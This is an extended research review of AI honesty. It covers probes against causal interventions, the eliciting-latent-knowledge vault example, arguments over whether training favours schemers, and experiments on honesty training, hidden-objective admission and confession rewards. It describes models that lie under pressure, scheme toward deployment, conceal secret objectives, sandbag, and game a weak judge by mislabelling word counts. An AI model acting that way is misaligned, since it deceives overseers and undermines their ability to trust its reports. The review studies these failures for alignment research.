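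Emneby and colleagues explain this result by splitting the activations into uncorrelated directions. For each one, the probe's weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the feature}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Suppose a direction that the network uses has variance 4 and covariance 1 with the feature, so that its weight without a penalty is 0.25. Another direction is irrelevant and barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001. In a sample of 100, chance alone will typically give it a covariance of about 0.001 with a feature whose variance is 1. Its weight is then 10, so the probe points almost entirely in the irrelevant direction. If $\lambda$ is 10, the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01.

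Testing the probe on new names would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the unpenalised probe's error rose to 0.38. But that check doesn't always work. Emneby and colleagues also tested a small transformer from Shai and colleagues' study of how such networks track the state of a data source. An unpenalised probe read those states about ten times more accurately on new sequences than a penalised one did, yet changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect. Changing them along the penalised probe's directions altered the predictions mostly as expected, so the network did use the feature, but the more accurate probe had found the wrong directions.

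A failed intervention shows only that changing one direction at one place had little effect. The layer matters as well as the direction. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that models handling several kinds of media are easiest to steer at an earlier layer than the one where a probe works best. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at an object's position affected the count even though a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layer, a probe could easily read the count at those positions, but changing the activations had little effect.

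A successful intervention shows that later layers respond to the direction as they would if it represented the feature. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give that the network uses the feature, but the intervention may push activations to values that never occur naturally and trigger computations the network doesn't normally perform. Interchange interventions reduce this risk by copying activations from real inputs. An intervention may also affect more than one feature. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model's activations distinguished going along with a user from agreeing on the facts, but adding a single direction could not change one without the other.

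### When the mapping is too flexible

A feature need not lie along a straight line in activation space, so some researchers want to allow more complicated encodings. They propose an algorithm that the network might be following and train a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. They then change a variable through the mapping and measure how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give, which is called interchange intervention accuracy. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that this measure checks only the algorithm's output, not its intermediate steps.

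*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this test becomes trivial if the mapping can be any reversible function. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations and that every output is reachable from each layer. A sufficiently complex mapping can then recover the original input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce new activations that make the network give that answer. Under these assumptions, almost any algorithm matches any network that solves the task.

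Experiments showed that researchers can learn such mappings in practice. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Flexible mappings reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task. A model with 410 million weights began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start of training.

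One reply is that these mappings memorise. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the new names was low. A second reply is to allow only linear mappings, whose accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitively appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. A linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model. Their argument is essentially the old worry about flexible probes in a new setting, and the same checks help. A mapping is much more convincing if it works on new kinds of input and fails on an untrained network. The proof also doesn't undermine tests of a single fixed direction, such as the one for birth years.

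### How often are readable features used?

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) comes closest to counting how often probes find features that the network doesn't need. It tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in training. In every model, probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from step 1,000 onwards. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. In four of the five exceptions, all early in training, the push made the answers worse, and in the other it made them better. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions.

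The models may still have used the information in those 43 cases. By the end of training, the largest model's outputs distinguished right from wrong answers well, so it must have been using relevant information somewhere. Xun tested only the probes' directions, and Emneby and colleagues' results show that these can be very different from the directions a network uses.

Several other studies found readable features with weak effects:

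- In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), probes predicted fairly well which animal Llama-3-8B would name in its next sentence, but copying the relevant activations from another prompt had little effect on the choice.
- *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that the Gemma model it tested represented whether an earlier gain or loss was final or only on paper, but changing this signal did not reliably change the model's risk-taking.
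- *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) looked for a shared signal of whether an answer was correct. Altering it changed 5.5% of answers on average across eight models. However, the signal was barely readable to begin with, since the probe's accuracy was 66% and always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.9%.

A model can also fail to use information on particular inputs. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time on questions the model had just got wrong, 37 times better than chance. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap between the causal information a probe can read from a model and the model's yes-or-no answers, with controls that make memorisation an unlikely explanation. The same information may still affect the model's answers to other questions.

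Other readable features do affect outputs. Editing the Othello model's internal representation of the board changed its moves, and removing the sentiment direction eliminated most of the tested models' ability to classify sentiment. None of these studies tested a representative sample of readable features, so they don't show how often such features affect outputs. They do show that the answer varies from feature to feature, and even within a single probe.

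In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, using prompts that told the model to answer factual questions incorrectly. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features in two ways: by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

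Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. So the model used some of what the probe detected, but much of the probe's direction had little to do with the model's answers. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, whether or not the statements were true.

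## Can a loss that scores only answers favour honesty over deception?

A model is honest if it says what it represents as true, even when it is mistaken. Developers usually try to train honesty by grading a model's answers, but a grader can only judge whether an answer looks true. A sceptic might therefore argue as follows:

1. Training changes a model only through the loss, which depends only on its answers to the training questions.
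2. An honest model and a model that says whatever graders will accept can give the same answers to all of those questions.
3. The two models then have the same loss.
4. So training cannot favour the honest one.

An honest model and a deceptive one that give the same answers have the same loss, but an implicit bias can still make training favour one of them. The two models may also give different answers. If graders make mistakes that a model can predict, a deceptive model that says what graders will accept has a lower loss than an honest one.

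### Truth and the grader's belief as rival signals

A small example shows both effects. For each yes-or-no question, let $T$ be 1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no. Let $G$ be 1 or −1 in the same way for the answer that graders believe. Suppose a model already represents both, but represents the truth three times as strongly. It answers yes if this score is positive:

$$z = 3t\,T + g\,G$$

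The weights $t$ and $g$ start at zero and determine how much the model relies on each signal. The graders supply the labels, so the loss is the average of $\tfrac12 (z - G)^2$.

If the graders are always right, $T$ and $G$ are equal on every training question, and each step moves $t$ three times as far as $g$. Training ends at $t = 0.3$ and $g = 0.1$, which gives $z = 0.9\,T + 0.1\,G$. The loss is zero there, and also at $t = 0$ and $g = 1$, where the model ignores the truth. On a later question that graders would get wrong, the trained model's score is 0.8 towards the truth. If the model had instead represented the graders' belief three times as strongly as the truth, the score would be 0.8 in the wrong direction.

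Now suppose the graders are wrong on 2% of the training questions. The loss is then zero only at $t = 0$ and $g = 1$. With a step size of 0.01, the model still gives the true answer to the misgraded questions after 50 steps, with a score of about 0.72. The model quickly learns to rely on the truth, which fits 98% of the labels. But most of the remaining error comes from the misgraded questions, and after about 800 steps the model begins to repeat the graders' mistakes.

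The harmful grading errors are systematic ones, such as believing a popular myth or trusting a confident tone. Random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, don't cause the same harm because they can't be predicted from the graders' beliefs.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system chooses a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, even if nobody could see it on camera.

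The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output section that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. Two very different reporters would do perfectly:

- **The direct translator** converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the room.
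- **The human simulator** looks at the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe.

If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. The simulator's answer contradicts what the predictor represents, even if the simulator has no motive to deceive.

More data of the same kind only adds cases in which the two reporters agree. Christiano and colleagues consider using harder cases, in which one person tampers with the camera in a way that would fool a second person watching, then labels the result. Suppose the camera has 100 flaws that a person could think of, and the first person exploits the ninth. The loss will penalise a reporter that imitates a casual viewer, who would miss the tampering, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for all 100 flaws. That second reporter will still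 fail when the AI exploits a flaw that no human understands.

AI assistants could help people understand more flaws, but the problem would remain for flaws that people can't understand even with assistants. Gradient descent may also find some knowledge much more easily than assistants could learn to explain it. Better labels therefore rule out simulators of less informed people, but not a simulator of whoever provides the labels.

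One contest proposal, described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, compares a reporter's answers in two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The simulator must give the same answers in both, whereas the translator can give different ones. Rewarding a reporter for giving different answers would therefore count against the simulator, though it might also favour a reporter that responds to some irrelevant difference.

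The vault example shows that a low loss can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that simulators are likely, because Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case where it fails. Their main case also assumes that the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. They say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find.

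### Which motives gain influence?

A similar ambiguity arises about a model's motives when it acts as well as answers questions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, December 2025) treats a motivation as a computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to a certain result. The essay uses a diagram of the causes and effects of reward to predict which motivations will gain influence through the actions they cause.

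Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a model that judges the response. Three kinds of motivation could earn the maximum reward:

- **Reward-seekers** want the reward itself. The essay groups them with models that want something else closely tied to being reinforced or deployed, and calls the whole group fitness-seekers.
- **Schemers** want something that they can get only after training, such as long-term power, and pursue reward because it helps them reach deployment.
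- **Patchworks**, which the essay calls kludges, combine narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the judge elsewhere.

All three could give honest answers throughout training if honest answers earned the most reward, but they could differ afterwards. A reward-seeker might lie wherever it expected a lie to score better, and a patchwork might be truthful in conversation but not about its code.

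The motive that developers intend can also earn the maximum reward, but only if the reward matches their intentions. If one of the tests is wrong, an agent that wants to do what the developers would want might write a correct program, report the faulty test and lose a point, while an agent that wants only to pass tests would keep the point. As with the misgraded questions, this error puts the intended motive at a disadvantage.

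An honest motive can win out even if the reward favours reward-seeking. The essay compares training to Bayesian updating, in which the final odds depend on the prior odds and the strength of the evidence. For example, if an honest motive began 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, and the reward favoured reward-seeking by a factor of 50, honesty would still be 20 times as likely after training. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But current models probably finish training without learning many of the tricks that would raise their reward, because they never try them.

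The comparison is limited because the outcome can depend on the order of events. A model that loses reward early on for a clumsy trick may never try a subtler version that would have worked. According to the essay, its theoretical model would be of little help if such effects dominate. Otherwise, the outcome depends heavily on implicit priors such as simplicity and speed.

### Simplicity

One argument for expecting schemers is that their goals can be very simple. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to do well in training, so gradient descent could select the simplest one. An honest model needs a goal that refers to honesty, which is a complicated concept.

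In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimates how many weights a schemer could save this way. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to represent what graders want, so it can save only on the weights that connect a concept to its motivation. Picking out one concept among $2^{50}$ takes at most 50 bits with an efficient code. At one weight per bit, the saving is no more than about 50 weights in a trillion. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that this advantage is tiny.

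Gradient descent may not even favour the relevant kind of simplicity. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* notes that a short program can often solve a problem by searching through many possible answers, but this takes a lot of computation. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each pass, and gradient descent selects weights that use it well. The best weights may implement many rules of thumb instead of a short program with a simple goal. One commenter on the essay replied that simple behaviour could still be more likely if more settings of the weights produce it.

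For the reporters in the vault, a penalty on complexity could favour the honest translator in a small system and the simulator in a large one. The translator may be simpler at first, because it has to encode only how the predictor represents a few concepts, whereas the simulator has to encode a whole model of human reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the translator could become more complex as the predictor does. Finding the people in a room is easy if the predictor represents solid objects, and harder if it represents atoms. The simulator's complexity stays about the same because it depends on the human.

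### Counting

A second argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, because far more goals would lead a model to scheme than to be honest. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce each model. Training may favour some models over others, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may choose it in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith gives more weight to a vaguer version, in which scheming deserves serious attention because a model could become a schemer in many ways. Overall, he estimated the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed models trained with standard methods.

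Belrose and Pope (2024) reject both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that, by similar reasoning, neural networks would never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers to the rest.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such functions by adding a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, compared with 98.5% for an ordinarily trained network and 50% for guessing.

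The result of a counting argument also depends on what one counts. *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole disc. Similarly, counting possible goals may give a very different answer from counting possible weights.

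Counting weights makes more sense because gradient descent adjusts weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures how much of the space of possible weights produces nearly the same behaviour as a given network. For a language model with 31 million weights, it estimates the chance of drawing such weights at random at about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

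They also compared an ordinary image network with one trained to do badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, more settings of the weights produced the ordinary network's behaviour than the other's. This supports the idea that networks generalise partly because more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones. If so, Belrose and Pope's example is a good objection to counting goals or functions, but not to counting settings of the weights.

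This evidence is limited. The badly generalising network had the larger share for much of training, until about step 30,000, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values. They also did not compare honest models with deceptive ones. A counting argument about motives would need that comparison, and evidence that gradient descent tends to find the behaviour that takes up more space.

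Selection could in principle overcome an enormous imbalance between schemers and other models. Carlsmith imagines $2^{100}$ schemers for every other model that does well in training. If each gradient step halves the number of remaining schemers, 100 steps are enough to make the numbers equal. But this works only if something in training distinguishes schemers from other models. If their loss is the same, the selection has to come from another source, such as pressure against extra reasoning.

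We also learn little about the vault by counting reporters, because the translator and the simulator are both specific ways of answering questions. Reporters that give arbitrary answers to hard questions outnumber both.

### Speed

A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal, and a model that wants to answer truthfully doesn't. Carlsmith considers a network that can perform 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If this reasoning takes ten steps, it uses 0.1% of those available. On a generous estimate, the schemer's simpler goal might save a million weights, which is only 0.0001% of a trillion-weight model. He therefore thinks the schemer's disadvantage in speed probably outweighs its advantage in simplicity. The comparison is less clear if the model can do this reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store the conclusion and reuse it.

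Lying can also take more work than telling the truth. An innocent suspect can recall what happened on the night of a murder, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep it consistent. But the extra work may be small for a capable liar whose listeners can't check much. Carlsmith compares this to an adult playing a game of deception against children.

However, pressure against scheming doesn't necessarily favour honesty. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that reasoning about long-term goals might fade if it never changes what a model does in training. The model would then pursue reward for its own sake, and would still have no incentive to be honest when a lie scored better. Simple habits may be faster than either kind of planning, but a habit of agreeing with the user can be as fast as a habit of telling the truth.

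Belrose and Pope mention another bias that might count against schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually as their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it detects a subtle sign that it could succeed. This bias doesn't count against the human simulator, which follows the same rule in every situation.

Speed might do more to separate the two reporters. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the translator can reuse its results, while the simulator must also reason about what a person would conclude. Christiano and colleagues found this more promising than the approaches they had considered earlier. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, just looking up the relevant ones could take longer than simulating a person's reasoning about an easy question. The translator's advantage would be most useful if the training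 questions required difficult reasoning that only the simulator had to do.

### What models inherit from human text

There is direct evidence that pretraining influences how a model behaves after later training. Current models still behave in many ways like their pretrained versions after reinforcement learning, and experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that fine-tuning often strengthens characters a model has already learned. Human text contains many honest characters and many descriptions of honesty. Developers can make an honest character more prominent by training a model on a written account of how it should behave.

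Human text also contains flattery, advertising and lies. Less obviously, the pretraining loss favours predicting what people will write even when they are wrong. A model that has learned to predict a forum post repeating a popular myth has already learned part of what a human simulator needs. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues warned that it could become increasingly unclear whether language models were using words to explain their own beliefs or to predict what a human would say.

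Pretraining therefore gives a model a basis for both honesty and imitating human error. The influence of pretraining may also shrink as developers do more reinforcement learning, because longer training on rewards can change more of what the model learned earlier.

### Reasons for optimism

Telling the truth may often be easier to learn than predicting what a grader believes. To predict a competent grader's beliefs about arithmetic or geography, a model usually needs the right answer and some knowledge of the grader's typical mistakes. A model that already represents the answer could report it, while predicting the grader would take an extra calculation that would rarely change the result. In the small example, this corresponds to representing the truth more strongly than the graders' belief.

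A few grading errors also don't necessarily turn an honest model into a simulator. The behavioral selection model allows for an AI that has mostly the intended motive, plus various less influential motives that cover the cases where the reward is wrong. For instance, a model might learn to repeat a few popular myths but otherwise report what it represents as true. The two-weight example can't show this outcome because it has no way to store exceptions.

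Developers can also reduce grading errors by leaving out questions on which graders are unsure, letting graders run code and check sources, or getting labels from people who know what happened. In the small example, cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.2% means the model begins to repeat the graders' mistakes after about 8,000 steps instead of about 800. A developer who stopped training after 2,000 steps would therefore get a truthful model at the lower error rate, but one that repeats mistakes at the higher rate.

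Developers can keep some tests out of training and use them to decide which model to release. This second kind of selection can favour honesty even where the reward doesn't. But if developers repeatedly adjust the training until a model passes, they may select for good performance on those tests rather than for honesty.

Belrose and Pope go further and argue that developers don't need to give a model exactly the right inner goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since either aim would catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope reply that the question has no precise answer and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is a good reply for questions that resemble the training questions, where a model that answers truthfully may be all a developer needs. The vault is harder because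 the system may meet cases in which nobody can tell whether the diamond is still there. A reporter that wrongly says the diamond is safe may then get a perfect grade, whereas a frog that snaps at the wrong black dot goes hungry.

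## What has honesty training changed in experiments?

Since 2025, several teams have trained language models on honest answers about the models' own statements and conduct, then checked whether the models became more honest in other situations. To interpret the results, we need a measure of honesty that doesn't go up just because a model knows more.

### Measuring honesty separately from knowledge

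In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compare a model's statements under pressure with its answers when it has no reason to lie. Each of their 1,500 test cases concerns a checkable fact. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by requesting a press statement that the truth would undermine. They also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Contradicting that belief under pressure counts as a lie, but evading the question does not.

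Accuracy can be a misleading guide to honesty. A model that knows 90% of the facts but lies about 40% of them under pressure would score higher on a quiz than one that knows 60% and never lies. Across 27 real models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that developers have reported scores for only a few newer ones.

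Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier statement was true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of clear cases, which suggests that most of the apparent lies were not mistakes.

But the neutral answers are outputs too. A model that repeated a popular myth in both conditions would count as honest, even if it represented the truth internally. MASK therefore can't detect the human simulator from the vault example, which outputs what people would believe with or without pressure.

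### Training on unrelated honest answers

In November 2025, a team at Anthropic published *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, which tested honesty training in five settings. Three of the settings used models that researchers had trained to lie about particular facts. The honesty training data contained honest self-reports on unrelated matters. According to Sam Marks, whose group did the work, the average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the same study, gives 65% for training on more general examples of honesty.

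Training improved the answers that the researchers tested, even though the loss never scored them. How much this shows about honesty depends on whether the models were really lying beforehand. A model that has learned to say the sky is green may now represent it as green, or may produce the sentence by reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving's *Did you lie?* examined seven families of models trained to lie and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. The Anthropic models did seem to retain some of the relevant knowledge. When the researchers asked them separately whether their statements were lies, the models' scores ranked a random lie above a random true statement 82–88% of the time.

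Reasoning models sometimes write in their reasoning that they intend to cheat and then conceal it in their answers, probably because training gives them little reason to hide anything in the reasoning. The Anthropic team therefore also trained models to be honest inside a separate, specially marked block of text. They gave the block a distinctive style, and in one version they trained the models to lie in their ordinary answers to the same questions they answered truthfully in the block.

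None of these versions did better than training the model to be honest in ordinary answers and then asking it to use the marked block during the test. The block still contained the lies the model had learned to tell elsewhere. Marks is still optimistic that a separate channel could work, but says it is harder to achieve than he expected.

### Admitting to a hidden objective

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training a model to admit small factual errors would make it admit to something more serious. They wrote 385 school-level questions and paired each with a correct answer in one example and a false answer in another. A follow-up question asked whether the answer was true, and the target reply was always honest. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the follow-up replies, so it learned to give false answers about half the time and to admit it when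 asked.

The researchers then gave the model tasks lasting up to 150 turns, with a secret objective and an order to conceal it. In one task, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and scored the replies with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The original GPT-4.1 denied everything and scored 0, whereas the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. The fine-tuned model almost never claimed to have a secret objective when it had none, so it had not merely learned to say yes. It also revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task.

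Li and colleagues varied the training data to find out what produced this effect:

| Training data | Admissions about hidden objectives |
|---|---|
| False answers and honest admissions | Near-perfect detection, 28–100% of details |
| Honest admissions only, with the false answers already supplied | Much worse detection on two tasks, no details on any |
| The same, plus an instruction to give false answers | Partly restored |
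| Hard questions, with admissions that match the facts but contradict the model's belief | Mostly gone |
| Hard questions, with admissions that match the model's mistaken belief | Substantially restored |

The last two rows separate honesty from correctness by using questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to call that answer false was factually correct but taught it to contradict what it believed, and the wider benefit mostly disappeared. Labels that are more accurate than the model's beliefs can therefore be worse for training honesty.

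Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning made the model less obedient, since it had been told to keep the hidden objective secret and an honest reply broke that instruction. Fine-tuning also reduced how often the model followed system instructions that conflicted with a user's, from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues traced this drop to the false answers, which the second row of the table leaves out. They think disobedience contributed but was probably not the main cause. The last two rows support this view, because if the model had only become less obedient, it should not have mattered whether its admissions matched its beliefs.

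### Why training needs some dishonesty to correct

Marks takes the second row to show that training a model to say something it already says, such as that elephants are larger than mice, won't make it more honest. GPT-4.1 judged supplied answers correctly 99% of the time before fine-tuning, so the admissions alone gave it almost nothing to learn. Marks described the effect on later tests as about zero, a slightly stronger claim than the published results support.

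The first-order formula explains both why this training does so little and how correcting one lie can affect others. Let $z$ be a score for an honest reply to a training question, so that the model gives this reply with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is $-\ln p$, and its slope with respect to $z$ is $-(1-p)$. Now let $z'$ be the score for an honest reply in some other situation. One gradient step changes it by about

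$$\Delta z' \approx \eta\,(1-p)\,(\nabla z' \cdot \nabla z)$$

The factor $1-p$ is the probability that the model would have given a dishonest reply to the training question. The inner product measures how much the two replies depend on the same weights. If $p$ is 0.99, the change is one fiftieth of what it would be at 0.5, regardless of how much the two situations have in common. An optimizer like Adam can enlarge small gradients, so real training won't follow this ratio exactly.

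Li and colleagues found that when they trained GPT-4.1 only on the false answers, without the admissions, its accuracy in judging those answers fell from 99% to 72%. If we treat these accuracies as probabilities, $1-p$ rises from 0.01 to 0.28. This training therefore seems to have created the dishonesty that the admissions then corrected. The correction could spread if the model uses some of the same features to be honest about trivia and about secret objectives, much as a shared feature for malicious characters could spread misalignment from code to medical advice. Nobody has yet identified a shared honesty feature in these models.

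Honesty training may not help much even when a model is dishonest to begin with. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied models with business incentives to mislead customers, for example about a refund. In one model, the rate of deception fell from 21% to 17–18% after honesty training. The uncertainty interval ran from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of more than 10, so the change could easily be due to chance.

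### When the reward ignores admissions

Developers often reward a model only for solving a task, which leaves open whether it will admit failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to report its failures, then used reinforcement learning to teach it an arithmetic puzzle in which it combined four numbers to reach a target. The reward depended only on whether it reached the target.

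Across 20 repeats of the training, the final share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Compared with the starting model, the admission rate rose in half of the runs and fell in the other half. In another experiment, the runs used the same random seed and data and differed only in how the computer split each batch, which affects only rounding. The admission rate still ranged from 19% to 85%.

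The instability also appeared in a behavior unrelated to honesty. When the starting model had learned to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to say it, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of responses after training. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, the model still followed the rule perfectly after training in 19 of 20 runs.

However, the reward did indirectly penalise admissions of failure. They appear only in failed responses, so training that makes those responses less likely also makes admissions less likely. In a small pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting admissions from this penalty raised their rate by an average of 19 percentage points. The exemption did not reliably make the runs more alike, so the penalty doesn't explain the spread between them.

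A penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed responses reduced the spread, though the smallest models then solved fewer puzzles. The penalty preserves whatever honesty a model has before reinforcement learning. To improve that honesty, developers need a signal that favours honest reports.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one way to provide that signal. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, which is a report on which instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for the honest confession.

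The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all answers, so it doesn't measure how often the model confessed after misbehaving. For example, 4.4% could mean that the model misbehaved in 10% of answers and failed to confess in 44% of those, or that it misbehaved in 44% and failed to confess in a tenth of those.

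Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that lying in a confession would usually earn less reward than honesty, even though the confession judge can make mistakes, just like the judge of the main answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of getting away with a cheat. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. In the confession, claiming to have solved the task might also fool the judge half the time. But admitting the cheat and pointing to the line of code that proves it might convince the judge 90% of the time, so honesty has the higher expected reward there.

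This argument works best for misbehaviour that is easy to demonstrate. If the judge couldn't understand the evidence, an honest confession might be no more convincing than a denial, so an honest model and a deceptive one could get the same reward. The argument also assumes that the model knows what it did wrong. OpenAI reports that when confessions failed, the model was usually confused about the instructions or unaware of its mistake.

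Some independent evidence suggests that honesty is often easier for models than deception. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models became more honest the longer they reasoned, and that small disturbances overturned deceptive answers more easily than honest ones. But in the MASK results, a little pressure can still make models lie often, so it matters that the confession reward removes the incentive to hide bad behaviour.

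OpenAI's researchers also tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge caught fewer of these failures as training went on. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet the model admitted its failures more often, eventually close to 100% of the time. Barak and colleagues explain that a weak judge can check a specific admission more easily than it can find the fault itself. The model's confessions were also mostly right when it had followed the instructions, so it had not simply learned to confess every time.

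### More honest or more thorough?

Marks doubts that confession training made the model more honest. Its training tasks did not particularly encourage false confessions, and GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well without the training. By the reasoning above, there may have been little dishonesty to correct. At first he suggested that the model had just learned which answers the judge would reward.

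Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, replied that the judge used in training scored the accuracy of the whole report, while a different judge in the tests checked only whether the report mentioned one specific kind of bad behaviour. Marks accepted this and now thinks the model probably mentioned more of its faults because it had become more thorough.

OpenAI's error analysis fits that explanation. The researchers looked for confessions in which the model had intentionally left something out and found none, either before or after training. Wu agreed that much of the improvement might come from thoroughness but would not rule out that honesty had improved too. He also noted that the model confessed slightly more often on some tests even when it had done nothing wrong, as one would expect if it mentions more possible faults in longer reports.

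The follow-up by Barak and colleagues used a newer and somewhat better training run. When the model had misbehaved, the main change was that it more often said outright that it had failed an instruction, instead of saying it was unsure. This makes confessions more useful but not necessarily more honest, since the model may really have been unsure before. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to avoid some consequence of doing well. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid the consequence.

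The weak-judge experiment is harder to explain by thoroughness, because the model was learning to mislead one judge while being candid with another. But the researchers did not repeat it without confession training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in the confessions' accuracy came from the confession reward. Barak expected that, without that training, the confessions would have stayed about as accurate as they were at the start. Marks thought they might have improved anyway, because he had seen models get better at recognising cheating as they learned to cheat.

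### A changed disposition or a better report?

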